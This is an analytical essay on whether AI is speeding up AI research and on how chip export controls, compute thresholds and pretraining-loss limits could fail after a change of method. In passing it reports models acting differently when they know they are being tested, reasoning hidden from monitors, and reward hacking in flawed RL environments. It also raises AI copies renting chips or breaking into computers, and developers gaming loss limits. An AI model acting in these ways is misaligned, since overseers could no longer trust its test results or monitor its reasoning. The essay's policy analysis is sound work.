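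In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same portion of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

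The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 means the model gives the right token about 2 per cent more probability on average, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17 per cent more.

With scaling alone, progress would normally slow. If each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the avoidable loss, and the avoidable loss starts at 0.5, the first increase removes 0.1 and the next only 0.08. A sudden speed-up therefore needs another cause, such as a much larger jump in compute, better algorithms, better data or fixing a problem that had held training back. AI systems could have helped with any of these, but we can't tell from the curve whether they did.

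LessWrong user gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks delayed human work explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research its staff had already done, and then scaled up quickly with compute it hadn't been able to use. The timing fits, since gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 and says very large training runs usually take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation.

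This account also plausibly explains the size of the fall. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, compared with less than 0.02 at the old rate. If the extra 0.10 came from two years of delayed work, that work contributed about 0.05 a year, more than twice the old rate. But the old rate was low partly because of the delay. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

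A backlog can only be used up once, so if gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again in 2027 unless OpenAI finds new improvements or greatly increases its compute again. If AI-run research is the main cause, the loss should keep falling quickly.

Some of the change might also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose the new one needs 10 per cent fewer tokens for the same text. Each token then carries more information, so the loss per token rises by about 11 per cent even if the model predicts the text equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its curve understates the progress made before 2025 and exaggerates the contrast with 2026. The switch wouldn't explain a fast fall among models that share a tokenizer, though. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is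 an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that the speed-up is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

Loss falling seven times faster also doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from RL. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from RL.

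METR researchers have since proposed that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which could explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when broader measures of ability did not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The loss measures one prediction at a time, while a reasoning model can write many tokens before it answers. A model could therefore become much better at solving problems with no change in its loss, as o3 did, or improve its loss without gaining as much from long reasoning.

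In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic's loss also falls over time, but its loss values aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because a different tokenizer or test text would change the numbers. A sharp fall at both companies in the same months would count against gw's explanation, since there was no reason for Anthropic to have the same backlog as OpenAI.

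### Research at Anthropic

More direct evidence about AI's contribution comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

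This estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

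METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If Anthropic now moves twice as fast as it used to, it would move 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplies its speed by about 1.7. METR also considers an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times possible, in which case the same 80 per cent share would mean that AI multiplies Anthropic's speed by about 1.2.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. The redactions leave readers relying heavily on METR's judgement, but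 they aren't a reason to dismiss the estimate.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in late 2026, offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor.

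This explanation fits the public data well, and Epoch AI had already linked the earlier speed-up to reasoning models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI help probably mattered in late 2025. But METR's 80 per cent figure refers to the more recent acceleration and rests on internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see. Anthropic's progress over the next year should help distinguish the two explanations, because a late switch to RL would give it a faster but steady pace, while growing help from AI should make the pace keep increasing.

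Experiments could separate AI's contribution more cleanly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave researchers eight hours to make a program for finetuning models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was only a pilot, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. The task was also a well-defined optimisation problem, the kind of work LLMs already do well.

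Counts of code are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. By a simpler calculation, if coding was half of a researcher's work and became eight times faster, the researcher would be about 1.8 times as fast. None of these measures shows whether the researchers had better ideas.

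### When AI research speeds itself up

The larger question is whether these gains will feed on themselves. Suppose AI systems do all the research and a lab's supply of chips stays fixed. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for even better algorithms. But the easy improvements also run out, so each new one takes more work. The outcome depends on the ratio

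*r* = growth in algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth in research input,

where research input is all the research done so far and both kinds of growth are counted in doublings. If research input doubles and efficiency rises fourfold, which is two doublings, *r* is 2. If efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, or half a doubling, *r* is 0.5.

If the amount of AI research is proportional to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes a year.

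| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (32-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 31 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 7.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.8 years |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1, but the change can be gradual. With an *r* of 1.2, a 32-fold gain takes only a year less than it would at a constant pace.

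It is hard to tell whether *r* is above or below 1. If, for illustration, research input doubled every year, a yearly efficiency gain of 1.6-fold would put *r* at about 0.7, and a sixfold gain would put it at 2.6. Published estimates of the efficiency gain cover that range. Researchers also made those gains while their labs were buying more chips for experiments. More AI researchers can't fully replace those chips, so progress with a fixed supply of chips could be slower than the historical figures suggest. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

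Scale-dependent innovations lower *r* further, because the part of the measured efficiency gain that came from larger training runs stops when compute stops growing. Suppose research input doubled each year, efficiency tripled, and a third of the efficiency gain, measured in doublings, came from growing scale. The estimate of *r* from historical data would be about 1.6, but with compute held fixed *r* would be only about 1.1.

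Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the correction is small. One reason to agree is that a leading lab would hold its compute fixed at a very high level. A lab that already had 2025's chips would have got nearly the full benefit of the transformer as soon as it switched, and future ideas that depend on scale could pay off just as quickly.

But gains of that kind would come in occasional large jumps, which a single value of *r* doesn't capture. If AI systems can only refine LLMs, *r* will probably fall as refinements get harder to find, and the feedback could stop before it produces a new method. If they can also find new methods, each one might make new easy improvements possible and bring *r* back above 1.

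## What a shift would do to controls on AI chips

A new method could also undermine one of the main ways that governments control AI. Algorithms are hard to keep from spreading because one can fit in a short paper, so governments have regulated the chips that developers run them on. Those rules depend on powerful AI needing a lot of chips, which has been true of deep learning but may not be true of whatever comes next.

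### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make them easier to control. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep them from a particular buyer. They are quantifiable, so a developer can report how much computing it did and others can check. They also come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest features.

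Finishing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, if each chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed and manages 40 per cent of that in practice. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw about 22 megawatts. Few developers can buy that many chips, and it would be hard to hide them.

Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to use this, including an international register of chips, a duty on cloud companies to report large training runs, and physical limits on how many chips a buyer can link together. They acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which uses more compute than some other kinds of AI, biases them towards finding compute important. They also list algorithmic progress among the limits of compute governance. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. That exemption makes sense while dangerous AI needs a data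 centre, but it would cover the small clusters that Byrnes thinks will be enough.

### Export controls and compute thresholds

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips that stayed just within them. Under the 2023 rules, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and a chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. An H100 scores about 16,000. Even the RTX 4090 gaming card was over the limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. But in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, which is somewhat better than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. He did not extend this permission to Nvidia's newest chips.

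Compute thresholds put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of training compute, but don't limit anybody's chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

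California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning, RL and other changes made to a model later, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law's strictest duties apply only to developers that have trained or started training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

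A country can have far fewer chips than its engineers could use, and a model can fall below a threshold even if its developer owns a million chips. A shift could therefore make a threshold useless while export controls still work, or the reverse.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *F* in

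ln *F* / ln *g* years.

The table applies this to four rates from the range of published estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 14.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 2.5 years |

If the compute needed for training fell a thousandfold, the run that took 32,000 H100s would take 32. Those chips would fit in four ordinary eight-chip servers and draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home electric-car chargers.

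The 16-fold rate is MIRI's estimate of how fast developers can catch up with an existing ability. A regulator may care more about that than about how fast the best models improve, because a threshold fails if a second developer can stay under it and still match a dangerous model. But some of the catching up comes from distillation, so keeping a dangerous model private would slow other developers down.

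Falling computing prices help smaller developers too. If, for example, each dollar bought 30 per cent more computing every year and efficiency tripled annually, the cost of matching an existing model would fall 3.9-fold a year. It would reach a thousandth of its original level in about five years, compared with about six from efficiency gains alone.

A new method that needed a thousandth of the compute would have all these effects as soon as developers learned to use it. The total fall in compute needed would be the same, but regulators would have no time to respond. With threefold gains each year, a threshold that California updated annually would never be wrong by much more than a factor of three. After a sudden shift, it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand until the next review, and even then the department can only recommend a change.

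To keep up with threefold annual gains for six years, California would have to cut its threshold from 10²⁶ to about 1.4×10²³ FLOP. A run of that size cost under $100,000 at 2025 prices, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies. The investor David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, already objects to a much higher threshold. In October 2026 he criticised a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, because 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million at 2025 prices, which many start-ups can raise.

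So a fixed threshold gets worse in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more developers of unremarkable models cross it, while better methods let more capable models stay under it. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging in its findings that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

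### Anthropic's models under 10²⁶ FLOP

Controls on AI chips have already eroded without a paradigm shift. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says this figure includes reinforcement learning and quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less".

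This doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53. The law applies to any developer that has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded that threshold. But duties that apply only to individual models above the threshold would not cover Anthropic's other models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most of them.

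backslashN worries more about international agreements. One proposal for a slowdown, called Plan A, would make new algorithms public, on the theory that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If a leading model takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP, there are more clusters to watch. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause could therefore not last as long.

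Nesov is less alarmed, because what matters is how much compute the dangerous models need. He guesses that Fable 5 may have taken 3×10²⁶ FLOP and that training has since become about three times as efficient. Matching it today would then still take 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If he is roughly right, inspectors could still find such a project now. If efficiency tripled every year, they would be looking for about 3,600 chips after two years and 400 after four.

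The disclosure also shows that a training threshold measures only a small part of a leading company's computing. At the 2025 price, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $67 million, less than 1 per cent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that this spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, which triples each year. Anthropic still needs a huge number of chips, but it uses most of them for other things, such as experiments and serving customers.

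Some newer proposals therefore count all of a company's computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log the chip-hours and purpose of each workload, and to limit the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support a similar cap in a California bill from December 2026. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

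If capable systems took less compute to train, a cap on research computing would still restrain large companies much better than a training-compute threshold would. The cap would also slow their search for a new method, because experiments count towards it. But the bill would exempt a group with ten H100s, however capable its system was.

### Other hardware, and computing after training

A new method might also run best on different chips. Graphics chips suit the dense calculations of transformers, but brain-like algorithms may be sparse and could run better on ordinary processors or a new kind of chip. Export rules that score chips by their top arithmetic speed would then restrict the wrong ones.

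How much this matters depends on who can make the new hardware. If it needs the most advanced factories, governments could rewrite the rules and keep enforcing them through the same few suppliers. If older factories can make it, many more firms could supply it, including some in China. The worst case for controls would be a shift to gaming cards, because shops already sell millions of them to the public. The United States could restrict the RTX 4090's export to China, but no government can easily take back cards people already own.

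Counting operations can also miss what makes a system hard to build. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This keeps the number of operations low, but the whole model still has to be in memory. At one byte per parameter, holding it takes nine H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A method can therefore use few operations and still need many chips, in which case export controls would work better than a FLOP threshold.

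Developers can also move computing from training to use. One estimate equates ten times as much RL with about three times as much thinking, so a developer could stay below a threshold by doing a tenth of the RL, then make up for it by letting the model think about three times as long on each problem. Neither the EU's nor California's threshold counts that extra thinking. But the thinking takes chips, and a service with millions of users needs a lot of them. A chip shortage would therefore limit a country more, so this shift weakens thresholds but makes export controls more effective.

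A system that never stops learning would make it hard to separate training from use. If 10,000 copies each learned on one H100 at 40 per cent of full speed, together they would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months. A regulator could reasonably treat them as one model that had crossed the threshold after its release if they regularly merged what they had learned. If they never did, they could count as 10,000 separate models, each using about a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

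### Tens of thousands of possible developers

In Byrnes's scenario, nearly all of these controls fail. He thinks a brain-like AI would need about a thousandth of the training compute of a 2022 LLM, mostly because he thinks the brain does so little computation. In *Foom & Doom 1* he concludes that once the method is known and developed, the actors able to train a superintelligence from scratch will "probably number in the tens of thousands", all over the world. He thinks it would help only marginally if governments knew where every giant data centre was and what code it ran.

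His figure of 2×10²² FLOP is 500 times below the EU's threshold and 5,000 times below California's. Ten H100s could finish the run in about two months, drawing 7 kilowatts, which is too little for anyone to find the run from its electricity use. Export controls wouldn't help much either, because ten chips are easy to smuggle or rent, and millions are already in use. Fewer new chips would limit how many such systems people could run, but wouldn't stop somebody from training one.

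Byrnes also thinks that campaigns against LLMs may help researchers who want to replace them, because these researchers can agree that LLMs are bad and present their own work as the safer alternative. He says almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous work of this kind already describes it in terms such as "robustness" or "controllability", and he believes most of them are sincere. Strict limits on large training runs could also encourage such work by giving ambitious researchers another reason to look for methods that need less compute.

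This conclusion depends on his estimate, however. If the first brain-like systems needed 3×10²⁶ FLOP, as Greenblatt's figures suggest, they would exceed California's threshold threefold, and training one in 90 days would take about 96,000 H100s, which a regulator could see. If efficiency then tripled each year, such a system would fall below California's threshold after about one year and the EU's after three, and would need only Byrnes's ten chips after nearly nine. Chip controls would then provide several years of warning, as long as governments recognised the first systems as brain-like.

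The condition that the algorithm be "known and developed" is also important, because tens of thousands of people may own enough chips but not have the algorithm. If one company keeps it secret, as SSI has kept its work secret, only that company could use it at first. Chips would no longer be the barrier, and it would matter much more how long the secret lasted.

### What the owners of large clusters would keep

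*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, makes the main argument that chips will stay important. It distinguishes between the access effect of better efficiency, which lets more people build AI with a given level of ability, and the performance effect, which lets everyone build more capable AI with the chips they already have.

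A thousandfold gain in efficiency would let a small group with 10²³ FLOP of compute build what a company with 10²⁶ FLOP could build before. The company could then build what would once have taken 10²⁹ FLOP. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap in ability between them would stay the same. New abilities, including dangerous ones, would then tend to appear first at the largest developers. Governments could watch those developers and use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences.

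With steady threefold gains, the small group in this example is 6.3 years behind the company. A sudden shift removes that delay for everything the company could already do, once the group learns the new method. For abilities the company gains afterwards, the group is again 6.3 years of ordinary progress behind. The most dangerous time would therefore be just after the shift, when many people would suddenly gain abilities that society had expected only a few companies to have for years.

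This argument assumes the company has the method too. A small group that found it first could be ahead for a while, but a company with 100,000 chips would probably overtake the group within months of learning the method. Byrnes doubts the company would have that long, since he thinks a system could go from its first impressive result to superintelligence in anywhere from days to two years.

A large developer's lead also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. If a small group's AI can help design a dangerous virus, a large company's better AI offers little protection unless the company or a government has already used it to improve vaccines or detection. The case for watching large developers is strongest where defenders can use their lead to reduce the harm.

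More chips would also mean more AIs. If each copy of a human-level system needed one H100, a group with ten chips could run ten workers and a company with a million chips could run a million. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of such systems. Running more copies would give large owners a big advantage in any work that many people can share. That advantage is less reassuring if one copy can earn money to rent more chips, or break into computers and use them.

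### Chips for finding a new method

Chip controls could delay the discovery of a new method if finding it takes many failed attempts, even if the final training run needs very few chips. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of the models it released.

By Byrnes's own numbers, a group with ten H100s would need about 58 days for each full training run. If getting the method right took 100 attempts, the group would need nearly 16 years. A company with 1,000 H100s could make all 100 attempts at once, though it would learn more by making them in batches.

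But researchers may not need full-size attempts. Sastry and colleagues note that the transformer's inventors used about as much data and compute as people already had. The larger model in the transformer paper took 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 40 per cent of full speed could do in 16 hours. Ten H100s could run 1,000 attempts of that size in about ten weeks, so chip controls would do little to stop research at this scale. Byrnes expects the next method to come from the same sort of work, by researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find.

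The transformer's history suggests that the truth is somewhere between these views. Inventing the transformer took few chips, but training GPT-3, which was based on it, took more than 13,000 times as much compute. Limits on chips would therefore have delayed a useful system like GPT-3 much more than the invention of the transformer.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Whether the next method follows that pattern depends on how its advantage changes with compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call innovations "compute-dependent" if their benefit depends on scale, including those that make small runs worse, and call the rest "compute-independent". They measure how much each innovation raises algorithmic efficiency, and estimate a method's compute by multiplying active parameters by training steps.

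Sanderson and colleagues take most of their evidence from published results, including the transformer's original translation tests. In English to German, the smaller transformer took 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP and did better than an older system that took 7.7×10¹⁹, a gain of about 23-fold. In English to French, the larger transformer did about as well as an older system that took 52 times as much compute. Both comparisons overstate the transformer's gain, because the older systems were ensembles, which combine several models and use a lot of extra compute to get a slightly better score. Sanderson and colleagues also estimate gains of about 7-fold from mixture-of-experts models and 4.8- to 7-fold from sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. They class both as compute-dependent.

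They then trained small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and neither helped nor hurt the larger ones. This fits the theory, but neither size was large enough for a compute-dependent improvement to help. The claim that such improvements help a lot at large scale therefore rests on the published results, where the data and many other details also differed.

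Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware can slow LLMs but can't prevent all progress. The slowing looks substantial from their numbers. A 3.5-fold gain equals about 14 months of progress at the usual threefold a year, but their examples of compute-independent improvements came out over a much longer period. Layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal numbers in a workable range, dates from 2016, and FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's main calculation, dates from 2022. The slowing also looks substantial in Forethought's comparison of two hypothetical developers, where the one that never bought more chips gained 155-fold in efficiency and the other gained 21,400-fold.

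If the next shift resembles the transformer, chip controls could become more valuable. Gundlach's exponents imply that a developer with 1,000 times as much compute gets about 15 times as much benefit from switching to transformers, so a country with few chips would fall further behind after such a shift. Byrnes instead expects a method with an enormous advantage even on ten chips. Nobody can tell in advance which kind is coming, but researchers could find out fairly early by testing a promising method at several sizes and seeing whether its lead grows with scale.

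### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a developer doing well despite chip controls. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier with similar or slightly worse results, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many. A rough count of operations gives nearly the same ratio. At six operations per active parameter per training token, DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens come to 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.8×10²⁵ for Llama. In 2024, a model close to the frontier was therefore trained with about a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

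Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that export controls can't stop a country from building near-frontier models. They also warn that the chips and several other things differed between the two models. Meta had chosen a simple design for Llama that uses every parameter for every token, so an 11-fold gap overstates how far DeepSeek was ahead of the most efficient American labs.

DeepSeek's model is also a poor test of strict controls. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. Nvidia designed it that way to satisfy the 2022 rules, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers skilfully worked around the slow connections, but they still had 2,048 chips for about two months, and the published total leaves out their earlier experiments. Much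 of the model's efficiency came from a mixture-of-experts design, which Sanderson and colleagues consider compute-dependent. A group with ten chips could not have done the same. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

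## Rules that do not depend on counting chips

Rules on training compute may soon miss leading models even without a paradigm shift. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AI companies and safety researchers have therefore proposed rules based instead on, for example, how well a model predicts text, what it can do, how much its developer spends, or what research people may do. Most of these rules would still work after some changes of method but not others.

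### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so the quality of those predictions should be tracked. He measures it by perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so it is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

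Loss is useful for setting limits because it puts a model's general ability into one number, it keeps falling after models have mastered most tests, and developers can measure it before RL begins. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, because a developer that gets the same loss with a tenth of the compute still reaches the limit. The limit would also work for a new architecture, as long as the system still predicted text.

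Kaplan replied in December that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the most obvious being that it ignores RL. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to put a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

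Developers could also make their loss look worse on purpose without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how training ends or adding other objectives. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. But to look worse on tests of ability, they would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to tokens that appear in the test text, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler trick might be to train a model to put 10 per cent of its probability on nonsense. Its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI since early 2026, that would hide about eight months of progress,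 and a little more training could undo the change. Auditors who could read the training code would probably notice both tricks. But a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or training objective, so it could be unclear whether it was cheating.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much more RL, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL environments (simulated tasks), and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic says flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

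Kaplan offers some early evidence that stronger pretraining makes models easier to align. Anthropic gave four Claude models their later training at about the same time, and their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan also concedes that a stronger pretrained model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. There is better evidence that heavy RL causes trouble than that strong pretraining prevents it.

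Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. Each company now measures loss differently, but they think an independent body could fairly easily fix this by preparing a shared test text. They worry more about what companies would do while the limit was in force. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, each company would end a two-year limit with an unused ninefold gain. It could use the whole gain as soon as the limit ended, and a leak could give it to somebody else. Lorica notes that Anthropic raises a similar problem, that labs could spend the time finding better ways to train. Some might look for a replacement for LLMs, so a limit on loss alone could make a paradigm shift come sooner.

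### Methods that do not predict text

A new method might not have a comparable loss. LeCun's JEPA measures its errors in descriptions it has learned for itself, so a low error could mean that it predicts the world well or that its descriptions leave almost everything out. Silver's agents would learn from rewards and might never train on text. Even some LLMs are awkward to compare with ordinary ones, because text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another, train on a different objective.

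Regulators could measure the loss of any AI that understands language by asking it to guess the next token in a test text. But people are worse at this than LLMs, so a brain-like AI could match the best human scientists and still have a higher loss than an early LLM, which would keep it far from any limit meant for LLMs. A loss limit is therefore a reasonable way to slow the present method, but it would be close to useless for the kind of AI that Byrnes expects.

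### Rules based on ability

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The added measures should carry over to a new method much better than loss, because a test of whether an AI can break into a computer, for example, doesn't depend on how the AI works.

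But most tests assume that an AI's abilities stay roughly constant after the test. If it keeps learning, it might fail a task in March and succeed in April without anybody retraining it. Byrnes makes this point in *Foom & Doom 1*. Testers could instead give the AI a week to learn an unfamiliar subject and measure how much it learns. That would take longer, and for a subject such as designing viruses, the test itself could be dangerous.

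Byrnes thinks developers may still be experimenting with a brain-like AI when it becomes superintelligent, so a rule that required tests only before release could also come too late. Developers would have to test such a system repeatedly during training and suspect that it was dangerous before it had done much.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that covers development as well as release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limits, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable.

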